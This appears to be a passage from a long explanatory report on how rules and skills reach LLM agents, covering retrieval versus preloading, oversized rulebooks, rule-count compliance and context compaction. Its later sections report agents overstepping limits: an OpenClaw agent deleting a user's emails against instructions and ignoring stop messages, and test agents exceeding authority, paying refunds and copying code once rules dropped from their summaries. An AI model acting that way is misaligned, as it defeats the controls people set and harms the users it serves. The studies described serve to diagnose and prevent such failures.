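In the SKILL-USE comparison, the harness preloaded the one skill that the task called for, so the agent didn't have to choose it. A shop doesn't know in advance whether a customer will ask about delivery, a gift card or a refund, so it must either preload everything or have software choose what to load.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, tested full loading at Workday, a business-software company. They hid a random code in the body of each skill and asked the agent for the code from the skill that matched a stated need, such as travel. With five skills, every model found the right code every time, whether the harness had loaded the skills in full or only their descriptions. With 50 skills, Qwen3-14B succeeded 13% of the time when all of them were loaded in full and 72% when it saw only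 descriptions and opened one skill. At 100 skills, the full texts no longer fitted in the context, and every full-text run failed. Full loading did better in one case, Qwen3-8B with 20 skills (68% against 38%).

These were small models with a 32,000-token context, and larger ones can hold far more. But in the usual error, the agent had the right text in its context and still took the code from the wrong skill, so preloading had replaced a failure of p with a failure of a.

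Agents that look up skills usually err differently, by opening no skill at all. Han and colleagues varied the number of installed skills under Claude Code from 1 to 10, 20 and 30. Almost all of the loss came between 1 and 10, with little change after that. The agents rarely opened a wrong skill, and when they did, it was mostly one with a broad description, such as "software-architecture". In most failed runs they opened nothing. Liu, Chen and Zhang found the same pattern with much longer lists. The shop's agent is therefore more likely to err by answering a customer with no policy in view than by quoting the wrong policy, and that mistake is harder to spot in the records.

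An agent can also open skills it doesn't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but didn't need its procedure, and counted how often six models left the skill closed. Models that scored higher on ordinary tasks tended to do worse on this test. The six models agreed on all but nine tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill needlessly on seven of those nine. The tasks that misled models were mostly requests for short documents, such as release notes or an inventory note.

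So a high trigger rate may partly come from a general tendency to open things without much judgement about whether they're relevant. That tendency is worth accepting for a safety rule, because an unnecessary look at the refund policy uses a few thousand tokens at most, while failing to look when it's needed can cost the shop $140. Preloading goes further and puts the refund policy in context for every delivery conversation, where the agent has to work out each time that it doesn't apply.

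### When guidance makes the result worse

So far a has been larger than b, so that having the text was at least no worse than lacking it. This is not always so. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, ran each task twice with the same model, once with a tool for searching a small library of skills and once without it. The search put the full text of the three best matches into the context. They then looked only at tasks on which the agent had retrieved something, and calculated

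RAE = (tasks helped − tasks harmed) / tasks with a retrieved skill

RAE stands for "retrieval-invoked actual-use effect". A task counts as helped if the model failed it without skills and solved it with them, and as harmed if the reverse happened.

The simpler method, comparing tasks where the agent retrieved a skill with tasks where it didn't, can give the opposite answer. On one set of 80 short Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 16 points more accurate on tasks where it retrieved skills than on the others. But this was because it had used the library mainly on problems it could already solve, and on those tasks it was 16 points less accurate than it had been with no library. The same bias could affect the estimate of a − b above, which also compares runs grouped by what the agent chose to do.

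Cho and Park tested 17 models, 13 of which retrieved skills often enough on the coding tasks to be counted. Across those 13 models and four sets of coding problems, RAE was negative in 34 cases, positive in 12 and zero in 6. In the worst case, out of 66 problems, the skills helped Mistral Small solve one extra problem but made it fail 31 it would otherwise have solved. In the best case, Qwen3-235B gained 13 and lost 2, out of 71. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B gained 3 and lost 42, out of 99.

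Cho and Park's control tests suggest that most of the harm came from the search step and little of it from the retrieved text. When they replaced the skills with irrelevant ones, corrupted ones or meaningless filler, RAE stayed negative for both models they tested. When the search tool returned nothing at all, accuracy over all tasks was still 10 points lower for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 15 points lower for Gemini than with no tool. With real skills, the drops were 16 and 18 points. The comparison is rough because the conditions didn't use exactly the same tasks. In about two thirds of DeepSeek's harmed runs and nearly three quarters of Gemini's, an AI annotator found no sign that the answer used the skill, which is consistent with the search step causing most of the harm.

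This is therefore stronger evidence against making some models search for guidance than against loading it from the start. It also shows that b can depend on how the guidance is delivered, since giving a model a search tool can lower its performance even when it retrieves no text. Most of the models were small or old, and they already did well on the short tasks, so their performance had more room to fall than to rise. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the newer models, the change in performance was close to zero on all four sets of coding problems.

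Stronger agents have a different problem, which is that they follow a skill only partway. Han and colleagues compared 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same tasks with no skills installed. Agents with a combined score below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they had without the skill, while those above it completed more. They suggest that an agent following half a procedure commits to an unfamiliar tool or format and then fails to carry it through. The causation could partly run the other way, since a run that goes wrong for some other reason will score badly on both measures. Average scores for opened skills under Claude Code were only 0.54 to 0.66, though, so many runs must have fallen below the 0.5 threshold.

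Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined such cases one by one in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmark tasks with different skills and looked for tasks that the agent failed with one skill but passed with another or with none. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 failures. They also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used much more time or computation. Because they searched for these cases, the counts don't show how often skills do harm. For a rate, they cite the original SkillsBench results, in which skills written for the tasks lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

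Only 2 of the 125 failures came from a skill that didn't apply to the task, partly because Dong and colleagues had screened out skills with off-topic descriptions. In 86 cases, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong, leave it out, or run out of time before producing it. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent reported a plain ratio, which was a hundred times too small. In another, the agent had to make several settings adjustable, including the choice of model. The skill's example showed the other settings but not the choice of model, and the agent left it out.

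A refund policy could fail in the same way. If its only worked example is a refund to a bank card, the agent may issue $140 in store credit without asking for approval. The agent would already have the text in its context and be following it, so neither preloading the policy nor improving its description would help.

In 114 of the 182 expensive cases, the extra cost came mainly from unnecessary work that the skills led agents to do, especially repeated testing and checking. In 46, it came mainly from the length of the skill's text, nearly always because the main body stayed in the context for the rest of the run.

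How well a text works also depends on which model uses it. *Skill Transfer* (2026) reports that a skill written around a strong model's habits lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on spreadsheet tasks from 48.0 to 39.5. The skill left out steps that the strong model took without being told. The still weaker GPT-4.1-mini improved from 15.5 to 25.5 on the same benchmark with the original skill, and reached 48.5 with a version rewritten to fill its gaps. That version also helped the strong model, GPT-5.4, which scored 76.5 with it and 67.5 with the original. None of the changes in delivery that Nakasuji tested affected success this much.

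*EconSkills* (2026) also shows that the form of the text can determine whether it helps. Agents looking up live economic data on websites succeeded in 41.0% of runs without help and 49.3% when the harness supplied one matching skill. The skill turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. When the agents instead got the raw record of a successful run on a similar task, they succeeded in 7.0% of runs.

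The effect also depends on difficulty. According to *ORAgentBench* (2026), skills written by experts in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, helped GPT-5.4 on hard problems and hurt it on easier ones. An agent that already knows a good method has a high b, so a prescribed method can only match the agent's own or get in the way. For a rule like the $100 limit, the agent has no good method of its own, so most of these harms should matter less. The exceptions are the policy with a misleading example and the agent that follows only half of the policy.

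## Can an agent work with its whole rulebook in context?

If agents don't open relevant documents, and an operator can't tell in advance which one to preload, the obvious remedy is to load them all. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge*. The bank's products, procedures and internal rules fill 698 short documents, about 195,000 tokens, and the agent serves customers in 97 tasks. The average task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

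In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's rules require the agent to check for open disputes, pending replacement cards, the age of the account and any unpaid balance. The customer owes $75 and has to pay it first. The agent must then check whether the customer already asked to close the card in the past year, record the reason for this request, and offer to waive the fee for a year, because the customer has held the card for more than two years. The customer doesn't know about the waiver and won't ask for it.

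A second language model plays the customer from a script. A program then compares the bank's database with the correct final state, so an agent that forgets the waiver fails even if it is polite. Human reviewers read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task.

The bank also has 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding their names in the documents. An agent that never reads the rules can't do most of the work, so b (the chance of acting correctly without the text) is almost zero by design. The experiment therefore measures how well agents find and use a large rulebook when they know they need it, not whether they would think to look.

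### The same rules, supplied in four ways

Shi and colleagues tested agents with different access to the rulebook. Some agents had no documents, and some had the whole collection in the system prompt. Others had to search the collection, either with a search tool that returned ten documents at a time or with ordinary file commands. A last group had only the documents the task required, which the researchers had picked by hand. The table gives pass^1, the ordinary success rate. For the agents that searched, it shows results with file commands because these four models did best with them.

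| Model | No documents | Whole collection | Agent searches | Only the needed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | did not fit | 24.7% | 39.7% |

In the last two set-ups for GPT-5.2 that involve no searching, the agent had every rule it needed in its context from the start. They differed only in whether the context also held some 680 other documents, which cut the success rate from 32.7% to 11.9%. Adding the whole collection to an empty context had raised GPT-5.2's success rate by about 11 points, and removing the irrelevant documents raised it by another 21. For the two Gemini models, adding the collection gained 7 to 10 points and removing the irrelevant documents gained another 22 to 28. Depending on the model, selecting the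 right documents added roughly two to four times as many points as supplying the whole collection.

GPT-5.2 also did better by searching. It passed 23–25% of tasks with the search tool, about twice its rate with everything loaded, even though only 43–45% of the documents it needed reached its context. Presumably it found most of the needed documents on the tasks it passed and few on the rest.

The few successes with the whole collection were also hard to repeat. Dividing pass^2 by pass^1 gives the chance that an agent that has solved a task once will solve it again. For GPT-5.2, this chance was 19% (2.23 / 11.86) with the whole collection in context, 66% when the agent searched, and 74% when it had only the needed documents.

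No operator can reproduce the results in the last column, because someone who already knew the answer chose the documents. The agent can also infer from a short, well-chosen set which topics matter. But the column does show roughly the most that better delivery of the documents could have achieved with these models, and even the best model failed six tasks in ten when given exactly the right text.

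### What went wrong

Losing track of a fact in a long text explains only part of this. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) filled the context with an invented encyclopedia and asked for single facts from it, such as the name of a particular star. All five models answered almost every question up to about 64,000 tokens. When the encyclopedia was roughly as long as the bank's rulebook, Claude Sonnet 5 got 85–97% right and Gemini 3.5 Flash 90–95%, depending on the text's format.

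Those are good scores for one fact, but the bank's tasks need about 19 documents each. If an agent finds and uses each document with probability 0.95, independently, it gets all of them 38% of the time. With probability 0.90, it gets all of them only 14% of the time. The single-fact scores come from different models and a different kind of text, so this calculation doesn't exactly explain the bank results, but it shows how a model can seem excellent at handling long texts and still fail most tasks that depend on them.

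Shi and colleagues had a language model explain each failed conversation, across all the set-ups, and then grouped the explanations. They attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient search and unwarranted assumptions. For example, one customer asked which account pays the highest bonus for referring a friend. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also describe referral bonuses for other accounts. Asking the customer one question or running one broader search would have avoided the mistake.

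About 14.5% of failures involved products that affect each other. In one case, a customer wanted the highest interest on savings. Some documents advertised a higher rate for pairing a savings account with a certain credit card, and many agents recommended that pair, but a different savings account paid more. About 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order, and about 4% from believing the customer. In one of these last cases, the system had shown the agent that a dispute was still under review. The customer then said the bank had approved all the disputes, and many agents paid out without checking.

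These four groups cover slightly under half of the failures, and the percentages are rough because the sorting relied on a model's judgement. But an agent can make the last three kinds of mistake even after reading every relevant document. The shop's agent could have the $100 limit in its context and still accept a customer's word that a supervisor has already approved the refund.

### Scores since March 2026

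Newer models do much better. As of 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives each agent a keyword search and a tool for finding exact strings, runs all 97 tasks five times and averages the results. The best agents now score higher by searching than any model in the March study did when given the documents it needed.

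Some of the increase comes from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a version with updated tasks and a grader that no longer misjudges some agents that recover from a problem midway. It reported that that month's changes raised scores only slightly. The new version is still hard. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 24.8% on it with keyword search, and 39.7% when the agent could also look up short rules it had written from the correct solutions to tasks it had failed.

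The 51% comes from newer models and a newer test than the 12% for the whole collection, so the gap between them can't be attributed to delivery alone. A current model might handle the full 195,000 tokens much better than GPT-5.2 did. The comparison within each model is more reliable, but it used models that are now several releases old.

### Obeying each rule and obeying all of them

A rulebook can also be too much for a model when it is short enough to read easily. Suppose an agent obeys each rule with probability q and breaks rules independently of one another. With n rules that all apply, the chance that it obeys every one is

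q × q × … × q = qⁿ

If an agent follows each of n = 100 rules with probability q = 0.99, independently of the others, it would follow all of them in 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of its conversations and break at least one in the other 63%. To follow all 100 in 95% of conversations, it would need q ≈ 0.9995.

Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that obeys each of a hundred rules in 99% of conversations could obey all of them in anywhere from 0% to 99% of conversations. The rate would be 99% if its failures all fell in the same conversations, and zero if each conversation contained exactly one breach. Finding out how often an agent obeys every rule therefore requires measuring it directly.

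Eliav did measure it, by having five models write a short essay with 10 to 160 rules to follow. Five of the rules were always the same: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and each percentage below is the share of 160 essays that broke none.

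| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Adding rules gave Sonnet more chances to slip and also made it worse at following each one. Its 93.8% with ten rules corresponds to q ≈ 0.994. If q had stayed there, 77% of its essays would have been perfect with 40 rules, but only 23.8% were, which corresponds to q ≈ 0.965. The mix of rules should have raised q, because the five fixed rules are harder than the word rules and make up half of the set at ten rules but only an eighth at 40.

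The wording and position of the rules mattered less than their number. Eliav wrote the same rules as a bulleted list, plain lines, running prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Gemini was a partial exception. With 80 rules, its compliance per rule was lower than with plain lines by 11 points for prose and 15 points for a table. In many of those runs it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance for two models, lowered it for two and made no clear difference for Sonnet, so an operator would have to test the position of the rules on the model it uses.

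### Rules that apply and rules that wait

Unlike the rules in most rulebooks, Eliav's all applied to every essay. The shop may have 80 rules, but a conversation about a cracked grinder involves perhaps four of them. If q were 0.99 for each, the agent would get all four right 96% of the time. An operator needs to know how much keeping the other 76 rules in context lowers q.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) offers some evidence from an artificial task. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, received meaningless text and a list of 1 to 256 rules, each telling it to replace one word with another. The rules couldn't contradict each other, and each replacement was either right or wrong. The 2,958 requests produced 642,430 separate trials.

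Kutomanov uses them to define a capacity, the number of rules at which the model still makes a given share of replacements correctly. He works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal about 2.9 when the success rate p is 95%. Each added rule r lowers the log-odds by a price a(r). If Δ is the distance between the model's log-odds under the lightest load and the log-odds required, then the capacity is the largest m for which

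a(2) + a(3) + … + a(m) ≤ Δ

The effect of the first rule wasn't measured because every task contains at least one. GPT-4o mini could handle up to 37–38 rules at a 95% success rate, but only 18–19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

The capacity of 37 rules is of little use to anyone deploying a current model. It also refers to single replacements, so it doesn't mean that an operator can safely write 37 rules. If a model had to apply 37 rules once each, with exactly 95% accuracy on each and independent errors, it would get all of them right only 15% of the time.

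The model made many more mistakes when it had to apply its rules constantly than when it applied them now and then. With eight rules and a text made of only eight different words, so that every word needed replacing, it made about half of the replacements correctly. With the same eight rules and a longer text containing 64 different words, it made nearly all of them correctly. A shop with 80 rules, most of which rarely apply, should therefore get much better results than Eliav's figures for 80 rules.

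But idle text can also do harm. Including the 680 bank documents that didn't apply cut GPT-5.2's successes by almost two thirds. Kutomanov's model could easily tell whether a rule applied, because the word was either in the text or not, while the bank's agent had to work out which of several similar accounts, fees and procedures fitted the customer. Idle rules probably do the most damage when they resemble the ones that apply. For the shop, a rule about parking at the warehouse would do little harm, but separate refund limits for gift cards, business customers and sale items could easily lead the agent to the wrong number.

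Earlier studies of older models found the same general decline as Eliav's July 2026 results. According to Kutomanov's survey of these studies, 20 models in the 2025 test IFScale had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Some models stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then dropped quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. In AgentIF, a test built on the real instructions of deployed agents, the best model fully obeyed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

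The survey also includes evidence that compliance scores may be far too high when one model grades another. When Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once, an AI judge rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but a program that checked the same requirements found that only 21.3% did.

### When rules get in each other's way

One reason for the decline could be that the number of possible conflicts between rules grows quickly as rules are added. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If one pair in a thousand conflicts in some situation, ten rules probably have no conflicts, while a hundred have about five. The shop might tell its agent to get approval for refunds above $100 and also to settle complaints about broken goods without making the customer wait. Both rules are sensible, and the shop might not notice that they conflict until a customer receives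 a cracked $140 grinder.

Conflict between rules can't fully explain the decline, because GPT-4o mini got worse with more rules even in a task where the rules couldn't conflict. It may have contributed in Eliav's essays, where dozens of required words had to fit into a limited number of words and paragraphs, so satisfying one rule left less room for the next. Rules can also compete with the task itself. Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which adding a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. In the same work, harder tasks made models worse at following form requirements in general, but hardly affected how well they obeyed prohibitions. That is mildly encouraging for rules like the refund limit, which mostly tell the agent what it must not do alone.

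In several of the bank's tasks, the rules are consistent with each other but conflict with the customer's request. One customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. One rule bars anyone with a closed account from opening a business account. Another, in a different document, requires an existing account at least 14 days old to open a savings account, and once the old current account is closed, the customer's only other account is 12 days old. An agent that starts with the closures can't then open the new accounts. The agent has to read both rules before acting, open the new accounts first and explain to the customer why.

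Outdated rules cause a similar problem. In another task, the documents contain four promotion notices. Two have expired, and those two favour different accounts. An agent with all the documents in its context sees all four notices and has to check the date. An agent that searches might see only the expired ones, so neither method is safe by itself.

The bank's rulebook is cleaner than most real ones. Shi and colleagues generated the documents from a single structured database, partly to prevent accidental contradictions, and added interactions between rules only where a task needed them. A company's handbook has usually had many authors, and some of its pages contradict others, so loading it in full would probably work less well than loading the bank's.

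Stating which rule takes priority helps. The bank's system prompt contains general guidance on when to transfer a customer to a human, and adds that more specific guidance in the documents may override it. The shop could likewise add a sentence saying that the approval rule applies even when another rule calls for a quick settlement. This would make the rulebook longer, but the agent would no longer have to decide which rule to follow each time they conflict.

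### What always-loaded text costs

An operator who keeps the whole rulebook in context pays for it on every call to the model. In a conversation of 20 calls, the bank's full collection of 195,000 tokens would add 3.9 million input tokens, while the documents that an average task needs, about 5,200 tokens, would add 104,000. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has already cached, the full collection costs as much as about 566,000 uncached tokens and the needed documents as much as about 15,000. Caching lowers both costs, but the full collection still costs about 37 times as much.

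Searching also fills the context and costs money. Each search in the bank experiment returned ten documents, or about 2,800 tokens, which stayed in the context. GPT-5.2 made about 18 searches per task, so it could end up with 50,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant search results, a quarter of the length of the rulebook. A task cost $1.00 to $2.15 when GPT-5.2 searched and $0.24 when it was given only the documents it needed. With Claude Opus 4.5, a task cost $3.42 to $4.36 with searching and $1.05 with only the needed documents.

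Waiting time can matter more than money in customer service. Using file commands, GPT-5.2 averaged 26 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged three minutes, with almost the same success rate. Customers typically waited three minutes for each reply from GPT-5.2. A short rule that is always in context avoids that delay for the cases it covers.

Formatting makes a rulebook somewhat longer. In Eliav's encyclopedia, the same facts took 22% more tokens as prose than as plain lines, 26% more with headings and bullets, and 37% more as a table. Since no format reliably improved compliance with rules, plain lines are a reasonable default for a long rulebook.

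Rules that are always in context can also lead an agent to do extra work, however short they are. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on real software problems with and without an always-loaded project file. Some of the files were written by the projects' own developers, and others by a language model following the advice of the companies that make the agents. The model-written files slightly lowered the share of problems solved, the developers' files helped slightly at best, and the cost of running the agents rose by about 20%. The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, running more tests and reading more of the project, but many of the problems didn't require this work.

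This seems to contradict Vercel's success with an index in the same kind of file, but that index led to information the models lacked. An ordinary project file mostly describes things a capable agent can learn from the code, and the requirements it adds apply to every task whether or not they help. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that these files should contain only minimal requirements.

A refund limit easily passes that test, because the agent can't find it in an order record and stating it takes about 20 tokens. "Always check the customer's full order history before replying" also looks harmless, but the agent would check the full history even when a customer only asks about delivery times.

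## Does a rule that was loaded stay loaded?

A rule loaded at the start of a session may be gone from the agent's context by the two-hundredth step, because the harness has compacted the conversation. A single chat about a cracked grinder will rarely get that long, but an agent that works through a whole day's returns in one session easily could.

### How compaction removes a rule

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe how Codex compacts a conversation. When the conversation passes a threshold somewhat below the maximum context size, the harness sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The agent then continues from the summary. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents work in much the same way. The full record usually stays on disk, but the harness no longer sends it to the model.

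The next compaction works from the earlier summary plus whatever came after it. If one summary leaves out a rule, later summaries will lack it too unless someone states the rule again or the agent rereads it. Summarising the full record each time would avoid this, but it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that cutting an 800,000-token session to 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes.

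The model also has to write the summary without knowing what the next request will be. If the morning's customers only asked about delivery, nothing in the conversation suggests that the refund limit will matter in the afternoon.

The instruction to summarise mostly covers whatever helps the agent continue. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is told to include what it has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It is also told to include constraints that should persist, yet summaries often omit them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest this is because an agent can continue a task without its constraints, though perhaps not correctly. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, add that people and models naturally describe progress as things done and things still to do,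 while a prohibition describes something that should never happen. For example, the shop's agent could write a coherent note that leaves out the $100 limit: "Customer 41 has a cracked grinder, order confirmed, refund still to pay."

### The deleted inbox

This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until told. According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one the agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

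This is Yue's own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files and wasn't sure whether any remained. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue sent several new messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Before compaction, the agent never deleted an email. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction,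 the agent deleted emails in two (8%).

### The Governance Decay experiments

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests the same effect on more rules and models. Each session starts with a message stating a rule, continues with a stretch of harmless work, and ends with a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program then checks whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule, for example by sending an email to an address outside the company.

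Chen ran seven models three times on each of nine tasks in seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions, or 189 per condition. Five of the tasks had organisation-specific rules, including a ban on purchases above $100 without approval, a rule similar to the shop's refund limit. The other four had norms that models often follow unprompted, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

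No model broke the rule when it was visible and there had been no compaction. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. With no rule, they did the prohibited thing in 47%, so a single compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of sessions after compaction, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4%, and GLM-5.1 in none.

Chen used another model to check whether the summaries from five of the models still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary still contained it, and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Many of these sessions included extra text meant to push the rule out of the summary, but a check on 81 sessions with ordinary compaction gave nearly the same rates, 0% and 40%.

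A summary that loses the rule may be worse in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed from the summary, and never when it was restored to the same summary. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length wasn't the cause here. But that is very short for an agent's session, and the test doesn't rule out an effect of length at 100,000 tokens.

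Chen then tested the five organisation-specific rules with one model writing the summary and another acting on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 sessions in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked like the most obedient model, but it broke the rule in about half of the sessions when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. The table supports a weaker claim, that the summariser matters more than the agent but both matter. The violation rate, averaged over the agents, ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summarisers, it ranges from 29% when Claude is the agent to 55% when DeepSeek is. The summariser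 mostly determines p, the chance that the rule is still in the context, while the agent's caution determines b, the chance that it does the right thing without the rule.

### How large is the loss in practice?

The 30% figure comes from a single-author study of short, artificial sessions, in which each model had only three attempts per task. It also depends on the tight word limit Chen set for the summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of sessions. With a 15-word limit, 23% of summaries kept it and agents broke it in 28% of sessions. Real summaries are usually much longer than 300 words.

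But real sessions can go through many compactions. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. Chen also found the effect in LangMem, an existing memory tool for agents, where DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM in 70%.

Salle and colleagues used longer, more realistic tasks, in which agents spent hours rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The first message set three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The agents ran in OpenCode with its normal instruction for summaries. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

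If each compaction lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did, only about 3% would be left after ten:

(1 − 0.92/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

About 36% were left. A rule in one summary is probably easy to copy into the next, so the first compaction may be the most likely to lose a rule.

The number of rules lost again depended heavily on the model. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Losing the rules didn't clearly lead to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often didn't noticeably lower task scores either, so an operator who checks only whether the work gets done wouldn't notice that rules had been lost.

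Ying and colleagues measured what agents do once the rules are gone from context. They wrote summaries that deliberately left out the limits on the agent's authority, then gave the agent a chance to exceed them under time pressure. Across ten kinds of work, five models exceeded the limits in 62% of 250 runs without the limits in context, and in none of 250 runs with them. In 12 of 25 runs of a customer refund task, agents without the limits transferred money they had no authority to pay.

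On four of the ten tasks, Ying and colleagues also tried summaries that kept the limits. Agents exceeded the limits in none of these 100 runs, compared with 87% of runs when the summary omitted them. The researchers decided what each summary contained, so these results don't measure how often real summaries lose a rule, but they do show that compaction is harmless in this setting if the summary keeps the rule. In an earlier experiment on six other tasks, however, agents exceeded limits they could see in 9% of the runs where they had the chance.

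### Where the rule was stored

Chen's most useful result for an operator choosing how to deliver a rule is that the rule's place in the context affects whether the agent still follows it after compaction. Chen put the same organisation-specific rules in four places and compacted the conversation. The violation rate didn't increase when the rules were in a system message that the harness preserved. It rose by 50 percentage points when they were in a user's instructions, 45 when they were in the agent's memory, and 33 when they were in a tool's output.

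A looked-up rule usually arrives as the output of a tool. An agent can therefore open the refund policy, apply it correctly for hours, and then lose the text when its context is summarized. The summary might still record that the policy was read, which would give the agent less reason to open it again.

The result for system messages is no surprise, because the harness never summarised them. What matters in a real product is which text the harness preserves or reloads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists this for Claude Code:

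| How the text reached the context | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | It stays unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder | The harness reloads it from disk |
| Rule tied to certain folders | It disappears until the agent works with a matching file again |
| Skill that the agent has opened | The harness reinserts up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total, dropping the oldest skills first |
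| List of skill descriptions | The harness doesn't reinsert it |

The last row, which describes Claude Code as of May 2026, matters for any skill the agent hasn't yet needed. If the first customer with a broken product writes after a compaction, the refunds skill's description may be gone from the agent's context, however carefully it was worded, leaving nothing there to show that the skill exists.

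Opened skills are better preserved, but the harness keeps only the beginning of a long one, so the $100 limit should be near the top of SKILL.md. Anthropic recommends putting a rule that must persist in the CLAUDE.md file in the project's top folder. A different harness may not reload rules this way, so the operator of a customer-service agent running on one would have to check.

### Which rules disappear first

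Compaction did much more damage to the rules that only the operator could have supplied than to general norms. Violations of Chen's five organisation-specific rules rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of the four general norms rose by 6 points. Compliance with the $100 purchase limit fell by 43 points, but compliance with the ban on revealing a social security number didn't fall. The models had learned in training to avoid most of the generally harmful actions, so b stayed high when the text was gone. A safety test that covers only general norms could easily miss the problem.

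Summaries of real work also lose some kinds of instruction more than others. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions between programmers and Claude Code, with 269 instructions that still applied when the harness summarized the conversation. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 37% of those about what to leave alone, and 36% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages. "Ask a supervisor before paying more than $100" is also an instruction about how to work.

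Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover a lost instruction about the product from the files it has already written. But those files don't show that the agent was supposed to ask first or stay out of a certain folder.

### Putting the rule back

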